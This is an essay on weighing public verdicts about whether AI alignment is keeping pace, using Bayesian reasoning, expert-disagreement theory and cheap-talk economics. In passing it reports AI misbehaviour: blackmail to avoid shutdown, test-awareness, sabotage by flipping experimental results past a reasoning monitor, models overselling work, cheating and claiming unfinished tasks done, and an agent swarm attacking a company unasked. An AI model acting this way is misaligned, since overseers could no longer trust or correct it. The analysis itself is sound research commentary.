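# How Much Weight to Give Public Verdicts on Whether AI Alignment Is Keeping Pace

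## What verdicts on alignment's pace claim, and what giving them weight means

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Developers already do some of this work on every model they release by testing it, checking its outputs for lies and shortcuts, and retraining it. This works only while a person can tell whether something is wrong with an output. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), who says the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans.

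AI capabilities are growing quickly, so alignment work has a deadline, though nobody knows when it is. If capabilities stayed the same, slow progress on alignment would mean little more than a longer wait. Missing the deadline could be hard to put right. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied these questions for more than two decades, argues that developers would have to solve, on the first critical try, many of the problems of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

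A verdict on pace is a public judgment on whether alignment work will be good enough by the time AI systems need it. The verdicts on offer vary a good deal:

- MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own included, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".
- Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from before the summer of 2026, calls the problem unsolved but increasingly solvable.
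- Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, according to a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.
- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.
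- Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies are "gambling with our lives".

None of the five says "on track" without qualification. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic make a more optimistic but narrower claim. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports them saying that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. That claim is about today's models, so even if it is true, alignment could still arrive too late.

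### The two claims inside a verdict

Anyone who says alignment is progressing "too slowly" is comparing how fast safety methods are improving with how soon the world will need them, but people often state their view on only one of the two. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is unusually explicit about both: capabilities are improving exponentially, more capable models have so far also been better aligned, and alignment is still not improving enough to match the higher stakes.

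Suppose two researchers agree completely about the technical work and both expect adequate methods by 2031, but one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2040. They will give opposite verdicts on whether alignment is keeping pace. A listener would be wrong to infer that they disagree about alignment research, because they differ only on when superintelligence will arrive.

Real speakers also differ on the deadline, so they mean different things by "in time". Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median arrival of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. MIRI gives a much wider range. Its researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Amodei's nearest deadline concerns something well short of superintelligence.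 In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Speakers also disagree about what would count as good enough. MIRI's target is robustly directing a superintelligence at the objectives its builders intend. Leike thinks people can aim lower, at a model that matches human alignment researchers and that they can trust to carry on the research. Someone with the lower target can look at the same progress and the same calendar as MIRI and reasonably be more hopeful. (Whether the lower target really is sufficient is a technical question, and a large part of the disagreement.)

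Verdicts can also depend on different conditions. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments intervene. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. As stated, the two positions are compatible, because MIRI's is about what happens if the world carries on as it is and Amodei's is about what happens if people choose well.

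A verdict on pace also differs from a probability of extinction, though news coverage often reports the two together. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The figures are not strictly comparable because their conditions and time spans differ, but the gap is still striking given that neither party thinks alignment is clearly on track. An extinction estimate also depends on what a misaligned system would do, whether anyone could stop it, and whether companies would hold back a model they did not trust.

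Before changing their mind, a listener has to settle which claim the verdict is evidence for. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, used the phrase "Alignment is not on track" in reporting the launch of the research nonprofit Sequent. The phrase could mean that the methods are poor, that time is short, or both. Hubinger's "not clearly on track" is weaker, since a person could say it while thinking success more likely than not.

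### Sincere, well placed, right

People arguing about these statements tend to mix up whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker is in a position to know, and whether the statement is true.

Coxon's case shows that answering one of these questions may help little with the others. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. That is decent evidence that he means what he says, since people don't usually give up shares just to strike a pose. But it is almost no evidence about whether alignment will be ready in time, because people fairly often make large sacrifices for false beliefs.

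Someone can also be better placed to judge one of the two claims inside a verdict than the other, because they call for different knowledge. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. That is a good position for seeing how fast capabilities are growing, but a less good one for judging the state of alignment methods. Hubinger's position is roughly the reverse. Outsiders see fewer of the companies' internal results, but may have spent longer on the underlying theory.

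A sincere, well-placed speaker can still be wrong. Leike recalls that earlier in 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive and rule-bending models to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. He had access to the evidence and was not writing for the public. He later wrote that the memo "didn't age well", because fairly simple changes to training reduced much of the bad behaviour. The Hugging Face attack came after that assessment, so perhaps the memo deserves another look. Leike was as honest and expert when he was worried as when he was reassured, so those qualities are not enough to determine which view was right.

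The Next Web sensibly treats Hubinger's 10% figure as a personal estimate, newsworthy because the person responsible for the work was willing to say it publicly. That willingness shows candour, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate.

### Weight as a likelihood ratio

The weight of a verdict is how far hearing it should move a listener's probability that it is true. The standard way to work this out is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

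odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means the speaker was equally likely to make the statement either way, so hearing it should not change the listener's confidence in the claim.

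Suppose a listener starts at 50% on the claim that alignment is on track, and a company leader with excellent access will confidently say either "on track" or "not on track". The leader would say "on track" with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for any real leader. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so hearing "on track" moves the listener from even odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a ten-point rise to 60%.

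Now suppose the same leader says "not on track". The probability of hearing this is the remaining 0.1 if alignment is on track and the remaining 0.4 if it is not. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the odds that alignment is on track become 1 to 4, and the listener's probability drops to 20%. The bad news therefore multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, compared with 1.5 for the good news.

Before the leader speaks, the listener should expect a 75% chance of hearing "on track" (halfway between 0.9 and 0.6). That means a 75% chance of moving to 60% and a 25% chance of moving to 20%, which averages out at exactly 50%, where the listener started. Bad news moves the listener further than good news does, but it is rarer, so the difference isn't a bias towards pessimism. A listener who expects to be more pessimistic on average after hearing the leader should already be more pessimistic.

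The same ratios take different listeners to different places:

| Probability of "on track" before | After hearing "on track" | After hearing "not on track" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% |

Two people can therefore give a statement the same weight, by using the same ratio, and still disagree almost as much as they did before. Both can be reasonable, and neither is deferring to the leader, which would mean adopting the leader's conclusion because the leader holds it. A listener who goes from 50% to 60% has made a much more modest change.

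Simple assumptions about the leader can produce the 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose the leader's private judgment is right 80% of the time, whether or not alignment is on track. A leader who thinks alignment is on track always says so, and one who thinks it is not still says "on track" half the time. If alignment is on track, the chance that the leader says so is then 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. If it is not, the chance is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6.

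If the leader were perfectly candid, with the same 80% judgment, the ratio for "on track" would rise from 1.5 to 4, and the listener's probability that alignment is on track would rise to 80%. If the leader instead had perfect judgment but the same habit of putting a good face on things, the ratio would rise only to 2 and the probability to 67%. On these numbers, perfect candour would make an "on track" verdict more informative than perfect judgment would. With 80% judgment, the ratio for "not on track" is 4 whether or not the leader shades the truth, because the leader in this example never says it without believing it. That result depends on the shading going only one way, which may not hold for a real company.

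A leader who would say "on track" no matter what has a ratio of 1, however well informed they are. So does a perfectly honest leader whose private judgment is no better than a coin toss. In both cases, the verdict gives the listener no evidence about whether alignment is keeping pace.

The ratios for several verdicts can be multiplied only if the verdicts are independent, meaning that, given the truth, each speaker would have been just as likely to say what they said whatever the others had said. On the numbers above, four independent leaders saying "on track" would outweigh one saying "not on track", but three would not, since three multiply to about 3.4 and four to about 5.1. Real speakers are rarely that independent. Hubinger's 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as an internal Anthropic document, and he thanks Leike, among many others, for discussions and comments.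 Hubinger and Leike see much of the same evidence and talk to each other about it, so counting their agreement as two separate findings would overstate its weight, probably by a lot.

### What sets the ratio

A speaker's access to evidence matters because someone who has seen the relevant results is more likely to give a different verdict if the facts are different. It matters less if the listener has seen the same results, since the verdict then adds little.

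Incentives change how often a speaker says something false or keeps quiet about something true. This can happen without anyone lying, if people drift towards the beliefs that suit them.

Selection concerns which statements reach the listener. In a large enough workforce, somebody will think alignment is failing even if it is going well, so the listener may learn little from one such person speaking up, however honest and expert that person is.

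The speaker's prior, the probability they started from, also affects how informative their verdict is. Someone who began almost certain of failure would probably announce failure across a wide range of evidence. They may have had excellent reasons for starting there, but the listener learns little from the announcement alone about what has happened since.

A claim is checkable if it names an event and a date, so that other people can later say whether it came true. A vague claim carries little risk for the speaker, because no outcome can show it was wrong.

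A long enough track record of a speaker's checkable claims would let a listener replace invented numbers like 0.9 and 0.6 with observed ones. No verdict on aligning superintelligence can be checked yet, so any record has to come from the same speakers' forecasts on related questions.

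## Judging the reasons instead of the speaker

Most of these factors are facts about the speaker. An old objection to using them is that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it and whatever they stand to gain, so a listener who wants to know whether alignment is keeping pace should look at the reasons. In logic textbooks, the genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from, and a circumstantial *ad hominem* is rejecting it because the speaker has something to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could still be sound.

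In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis invented the name "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to make the mistake. His example was a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Others can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking his arithmetic, and his wishes become relevant only if it is wrong. Lewis also saw that both sides of any dispute can do this. People can attribute Leike's optimism to his salary or Hubinger's worry to a gloomy temperament without addressing alignment itself.

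The objection is right about arguments, but many public verdicts aren't arguments. When Coxon wrote that two companies are gambling with people's lives, a reader who saw only that phrase had little but Coxon's word to go on. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Hitchcock answers no, and points out that doubting what someone asserts on their own say-so is a reply to a statement, not to an argument. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, thinks doubting an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake, provided the doubt is presumptive and provisional. A listener can therefore start out wary of an Anthropic employee's reassurance, but should be willing to drop the wariness if the reasoning checks out.

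### Why a full argument can make the speaker irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, turns the objection into a claim about probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

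This follows from how experts come to hold their beliefs, at least in theory. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because of those arguments:

truth → argument → expert's belief

Someone who can't see the argument can treat the expert's belief as a sign that a good one exists. Someone who has the whole argument in front of them no longer needs the sign. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given":

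P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and wets the pavement. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once they know the sprinkler is running, they should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

The technical name for this is conditional independence. Once the listener has the full argument, the expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of facts about the speaker, whether admirable or discreditable, so neither the shares Coxon gave up nor Leike's salary would change how much weight a complete argument deserves.

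Yudkowsky doesn't think that hearing an argument ever makes the speaker's authority completely irrelevant. A better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument should have included, and judging a particular step may take intuition that comes only with decades of experience. He would believe E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability theory, slightly more readily than himself on the same statement about Bayesian probability. But he thinks a stronger argument can outweigh this small advantage, and mentions having found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

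### What the published argument leaves out

The economist Robin Hanson replied under the post that people rarely give their full technical case, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought people rely too much on authority when they could partly evaluate the arguments. Hanson's point seems especially important for verdicts on alignment, because some of the most relevant evidence is private.

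Employees of AI companies see unreleased models and internal tests. This evidence shapes their opinions even when they don't publish it, so their opinions can be informative even to someone who has read their essays. In *Alignment is not solved*, for example, Leike reports that new training material cut "agentic misalignment" (such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown) to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He also reports that Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate how much of the improvement came from models noticing that they were in a test, and concluded that this played a fairly minor part. Outsiders can follow this reasoning but can't rerun most of the work, so for those steps they have to rely on Leike's competence and honesty.

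Evidence can also mislead even when every published item is true, if the speaker chose which items to show. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests on a model, and a well-aligned model passes each test with probability 0.8 while a badly aligned one passes with probability 0.4. If an outsider picks three tests at random and the model passes them all, the likelihood ratio in favour of "well aligned" is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A listener who initially thought the model had a 50% chance of being well aligned should raise that to about 89%.

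If the company instead publishes its three best results, the same three passes are very weak evidence. A well-aligned model would almost always pass at least three tests out of ten, but a badly aligned one would do so about 83% of the time. The ratio is only about 1.2, so the listener should go from 50% to 55%. The published results are the same in both cases, and only the selection differs. Incentives can therefore matter even to a listener who looks only at the evidence.

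The evidence a speaker volunteers against their own case gives some idea of how selective they have been. Leike says his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve supervision of "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clean way to score an answer, and made little progress. Someone showing only their best results would probably have left that out.

Yudkowsky's result also assumes that the listener can follow the argument, since otherwise the technical case is "just impressive noises". In a comment under the post, he gave global warming as an exception, because there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check them personally will do even worse than someone who tries to choose an authority. A commenter in 2024 added that audiences who fall for skilled cranks tend to think themselves qualified to judge. On alignment, Hubinger and Leike both write fairly plain English,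 and a careful reader can see how each argument fits together. But judging whether a certain kind of training will produce power-seeking models is much harder, and specialists disagree about it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a layperson who faces two disagreeing experts and can't settle the matter alone. He lists five kinds of evidence such a person might use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

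Arguments can help even a listener who can't assess the premises. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and the other has no replies, Goldman thinks the listener has some reason to infer that the first knows more. This inference is weak in online debates, because silence in a comment thread often just means that someone is busy. When the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso listed several remaining disagreements under Hubinger's essay, he sensibly asked readers not to hold a lack of reply against Hubinger. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more skeptical, and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

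Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if they would be just as likely to agree with the first whether the claim was true or false. This applies even to someone who follows a colleague only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same either way. Someone who hears the colleague's reasons, checks them for flaws and then agrees does add some evidence, and discussion between alignment researchers is probably closer to this. Levy replies that outsiders can't easily distinguish these two kinds of agreement, since scientists rightly depend on each other all the time and only people in a field know how much dependence is healthy.

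Job titles and other credentials are one form of appraisal by other experts. They don't help a reader choose between Hubinger and Leike, who both hold senior alignment posts at the same company. They are also evidence only of skill at aligning present models, because nobody has yet had the chance to show skill at aligning a superintelligence.

To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Research sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap might arise because companies sponsor research on their more promising drugs, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole research group shares, because agreement from colleagues then looks like confirmation.

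Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. A claim that only experts can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check, as an eclipse forecast does on the day of the eclipse. Claims about aligning superintelligence aren't yet that easy to check. Leike's plan to have an AI do the research did once have a four-year target, however, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

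Levy objects that laypeople can use these criteria to extend trust they have already placed well, but not to work out whom to trust when they are lost. He is probably right that a layperson couldn't use any of the five to decide whether to believe Hubinger or Leike. But a layperson can attempt the easier task of finding where the two disagree.

### Where Hubinger and Leike part

Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, and Leike's essay followed in January 2026. The titles sound alike, but Leike says he has never been more optimistic. They agree on a lot:

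- Current models are pretty well aligned. Researchers have found worrying behaviour, including deception and cheating on tests, but have mostly been able to detect it and reduce it.
- Nobody has solved the problem of overseeing models whose work people can't understand, but current models aren't at that stage.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could produce deceptive models with goals of their own, and developers haven't finished scaling it up.
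- Getting AI to do alignment research is a good plan.
- There may not be much time once AI research speeds up.

Leike's optimism comes from the argument he builds on these premises. He wants to hand the research to a model that would only have to match human alignment researchers. Because it would work in their field, they could read and understand its work, and the unsolved problem of superhuman oversight wouldn't arise yet. If humans can work out how to align superintelligence, so can a human-level automated researcher.

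Unlike him, Hubinger thinks people may not be able to trust that model without first solving some of the hard problems. That depends on whether an AI that can do most of the research comes before one whose misalignment people can't catch.

In his reply to Garriga-Alonso, he worries about sabotage. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could align the successor to itself instead of to people. It could do this simply by flipping the sign on some experimental results, which takes so little thought that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning might see nothing wrong. Human researchers could understand every page of the work and still miss it. The main question is therefore whether being able to read a researcher's work is enough to establish that the researcher is honest.

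How much this matters depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned in the first place. Early in 2024 Hubinger gave three ways it could happen, each with a probability of being catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at sufficient scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that accidentally favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% | no new figure |
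| Heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | no new figure |

The third worries Hubinger most. A model trained to run a business over a long period gets rewarded for gathering resources and influence, and might learn to pursue them as goals. He says developers have done little training of this kind so far, so there has been little chance to observe the problem.

Leike's main evidence is the improvement Anthropic measured in 2025. In the tests, an AI auditor tries to provoke a model into misbehaving in invented scenarios, and another AI judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. This is good evidence that researchers can fix bad behaviour they can detect, but much weaker evidence about what long-horizon training would do. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*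 (2026) criticises casual optimists for not answering Hubinger on this point. Leike isn't a casual optimist, but he too writes about reinforcement learning in general and doesn't address long tasks.

Hubinger's side of the argument has weak spots too. Garriga-Alonso argued that each aligned model could help align a slightly smarter one. Hubinger answered that capabilities grow exponentially, so each step will be larger than the last. A commenter who had worked on a capabilities index at the research group Epoch AI pointed out that scores on the index rise in a straight line, and whether progress looks exponential depends on the units. Hubinger conceded that the measurement was tricky but held to his view, citing AI revenue and the length of the tasks models can complete. Even without knowing where anyone works, a reader can see that this part of his case looks less secure than the part about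 sabotage.

Their employer doesn't explain the disagreement, because both writers worked at Anthropic. Views outside Anthropic vary even more. Garriga-Alonso, who has not worked there according to Transformer's account of his career, quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and set out his case in *Alignment will happen by default*. Yudkowsky replied to Hubinger's essay that Claude 3 Opus had come "not more than one millionth" of the way towards values that would, on full reflection, turn out as good as an ordinary person's.

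A common employer could more easily account for something the two agree on, such as the premise that current models are pretty well aligned.

### An outsider's reading of current models

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes that premise. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026), he reports that the models he worked with, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite commonly cheat without making it clear. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its output. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't.

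Opus 4.5 is also the model that Leike says had the best audit results of Anthropic's 2025 releases. Both accounts can be accurate because they cover different situations. Leike's auditor looks for misbehaviour in scenarios like an imminent shutdown, while Greenblatt was giving models long, hard tasks with little supervision. Greenblatt says this makes the problems more common and more visible than they would be in ordinary use. His evidence is mostly his own experience, plus impressions from others, with no systematic score. Leike has a score, but it comes from a test that his own company uses to guide its fixes.

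Greenblatt also asks why the models seemed worse to him than Anthropic's published descriptions had led him to expect. He attributes part of the difference to his unusual use of them and part to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own metrics and internal experience. He doesn't think these factors explain everything, and says commercial incentives or other biases might account for the rest. He avoids Bulverism by describing what he takes to be the error before tentatively suggesting a motive for it.

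Greenblatt's observations bear on the step where Hubinger and Leike disagree. The misbehaviour was worst on tasks that are hard to check, and Leike classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task. Greenblatt also had separate copies of the AI review the work. They sometimes missed cheating even when he had told them to look for that exact kind, and he found that runs that cheated could accomplish less but look better. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal or sabotaging anything. But if sloppy work can get past a reviewer by accident, deliberate sabotage should be at least as hard to catch. Leike can fairly reply that he is relying on human experts, who may read more carefully than these AI reviewers did.

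Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he saw will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer a leading obstacle to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work where human experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

He is outside Anthropic, but six of the people he thanks for comments or discussion, including Leike, also appear in Hubinger's acknowledgements. That overlap weakens the case for treating his essay as fully independent. Still, he clearly wasn't just echoing the people he talked to, since he argues against a view he says is especially common among AI company employees.

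He agrees with both of them on the harder problem. He told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman. An employer's influence might explain why two people at Anthropic think well of its current models, but it can't explain why all three think overseeing superhuman ones remains unsolved. Their agreement about the future problem therefore deserves more weight than the Anthropic pair's agreement about the present. But all three belong to the same research community, so they could still share the kind of field-wide bias Goldman describes.

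## How incentives change what a statement reveals

An employer can bias what people say about its models in at least four ways, and only one, lying, requires the speaker to say something they don't believe. A speaker can also mislead by telling only part of what they know. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) quotes an internal memo from the investment bank Morgan Stanley proposing a policy "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients", which an analyst could obey without writing anything false.

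In the other two cases, people say what they believe. They can come to believe what benefits them, for instance by applying less scrutiny to arguments they like. Or a company can hire and promote people who already held the convenient view, without changing anyone's opinion.

Someone who read all of a company's private messages would catch the liars and perhaps the people who were leaving things out, but the sincere employees would look the same in private as in public. Selection by belief is especially hard to spot. Suppose 70% of qualified researchers would be optimistic if alignment were on track, and 40% if it weren't. An optimist picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. At a company that employed only optimists, every researcher would be optimistic either way, so the ratio would be 1, even though each of them had judged the evidence honestly. (Anthropic clearly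 doesn't go that far, since it employs Hubinger.)

### Cheap talk

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from someone who is free to lie. In its model, a speaker knows something that a listener has to act on. The talk is "cheap" because the speaker gives up nothing by sending any message, and the listener can't check it.

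Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, sets out the simplest version. The true state, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a verdict on pace, 0 could stand for alignment in hopeless shape and 1 for alignment in excellent shape. The listener chooses an action a, here how confident to be, and loses (θ − a)². The speaker loses (θ + b − a)², so they want the listener's confidence to exceed the ideal by b. Both of them know b. The result follows in five steps:

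1. Exact honesty can't last. If b is 1/20 and the listener takes reports at face value, a speaker who sees 0.50 will report 0.55. A listener who expects this will subtract 0.05, which gives the speaker a reason to add more.
2. Vagueness can last. Suppose the speaker reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in, and the listener picks the midpoint of that interval. To exaggerate, the speaker now has to jump to the next midpoint, which may be further than they want to go.
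3. A speaker exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. Their ideal action, θₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This works out as θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.
4. With b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. If the first has length x, three of them fit when x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1. That gives x = 2/15, with cut points at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals can't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.
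5. With b = 1/4, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by 1, which is the whole scale. Not even two intervals fit, so no message carries any information.

The theorem behind these steps still holds. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its original proof and repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

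With b = 1/20, the speaker can in effect say "bad", "middling" or "good". If the speaker wants to reassure people, "bad" covers 13% of the scale and "good" covers 53%, so the speaker is much more precise when the news is bad. For a speaker who gains from alarm, these percentages are swapped, and "bad" becomes the vague message.

A speaker with a modest bias can still convey a lot of information. The listener's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.29 with no message and 0.13 with the three messages. The speaker doesn't gain from the bias on average, because the listener allows for it. Both would be better off if the speaker could commit to telling the truth.

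A comparison can also be believable when a boast wouldn't be. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one and doesn't care which. Praise for both is worthless, since the seller would offer it regardless. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an executive who wants the public to feel confident might still be a good source on which of two safety problems is in worse shape. Wolitzky is unsure how robust the result is, since a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might recommend the preferred one.

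Crawford and Sobel's least realistic assumption, when applied to AI, is that the listener knows b, the size of the speaker's bias. Nobody can quantify how much more confident a given executive would like the public to be. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain points out that Crawford and Sobel don't cover a listener who is unsure of the speaker's incentives.

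### When lying is impossible or costly

At the other extreme, people can withhold information but can't falsify it. Grossman and Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places it at the opposite end of a continuum from cheap talk.

Suppose several companies have each run a safety test scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and everybody knows that they ran it. If listeners assumed that a silent company had scored 50, every company with more than 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so every company above 25 would publish too, and so on. In the end, only a company that scored 0 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so listeners should assume that a silent company scored 0.

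This reasoning holds only if listeners know the company has a score to publish. If they think there is a 50% chance that it never ran the test, a company that scored below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no score. A public list of the tests a company has run is therefore useful to outsiders, even without the results.

Most verdicts on whether alignment is keeping pace are hard to verify and carry little penalty if false. *Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, contrasts certain company filings, which others can partly verify, with managers' earnings forecasts. US law gives managers some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, so they may risk less by lying in one. A published test result is more like a filing, and "alignment will be ready in time" is more like a forecast, though an earnings forecast can be checked within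 a year or so.

A speaker can make a cheap message more credible by paying for it, but the price has to be one that someone who knew otherwise would be less willing to pay. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals of this kind, which economists associate with Michael Spence, from "burned money", which costs everyone the same whatever they know. An even-money bet of $1,000 that alignment methods will pass some agreed test by 2028 is a signal in Spence's sense. Someone who privately puts the chance at 80% expects to gain $600, and someone who puts it at 20% expects to lose $600. A $1,000 advertisement costs both of them $1,000, so it mostly shows how much they want people to believe them. (The same question applies to a resignation: would it have been any harder for someone who privately believed the opposite?)

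A statement against interest is one that hurts the speaker's interests, so self-interest is a less likely explanation for it. The main advantage of such statements is that they don't need to be discounted for the speaker's incentives, though people sometimes treat them as extra strong evidence. When the company leader in the earlier example shaded the truth, only "on track" became weaker evidence, and "not on track" was as strong as it would have been from a candid leader. It could be stronger if the leader admitted trouble only when the evidence was overwhelming.

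People usually have several interests at once, so it can be hard to tell whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. Cain cites research by Mercer finding that managers who volunteer bad news about future earnings gain credibility, at least in the short term. If admitting trouble makes speakers more credible, a shrewd speaker might do it for that reason alone.

### Sponsored trials and underwriters' tips

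Medicine has a large body of evidence on how interests affect research. The Cochrane systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers, most of which compare drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60% of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about 80% of the manufacturers' studies would.

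The manufacturers' studies did no worse than the others on most standard checks of method, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people in the study from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of the other studies. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed this problem. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how the question is framed and selective reporting of results. It also quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, as saying that the review provides "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong, since the review grades the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

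Even if the 1.34 is exactly right, a reader can't work out from it how much to discount a sponsored conclusion. Suppose independent researchers call a drug effective 70% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. If sponsorship multiplies both rates by 1.34, they become 94% and 54%, and the ratio is still 1.75. But if half of all drugs work, sponsored researchers could produce the same overall gap by calling a drug effective 74% of the time whether it works or not, and the ratio would then be 1. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires knowing which drugs worked.

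Stock tips are easier to score. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank manages the sale for a fee, and the bank's analysts later advise investors on the shares. Those analysts may know the company unusually well because they often helped vet it. Their advice should be better than other people's if that knowledge matters most, and worse if the bank's financial interest does.

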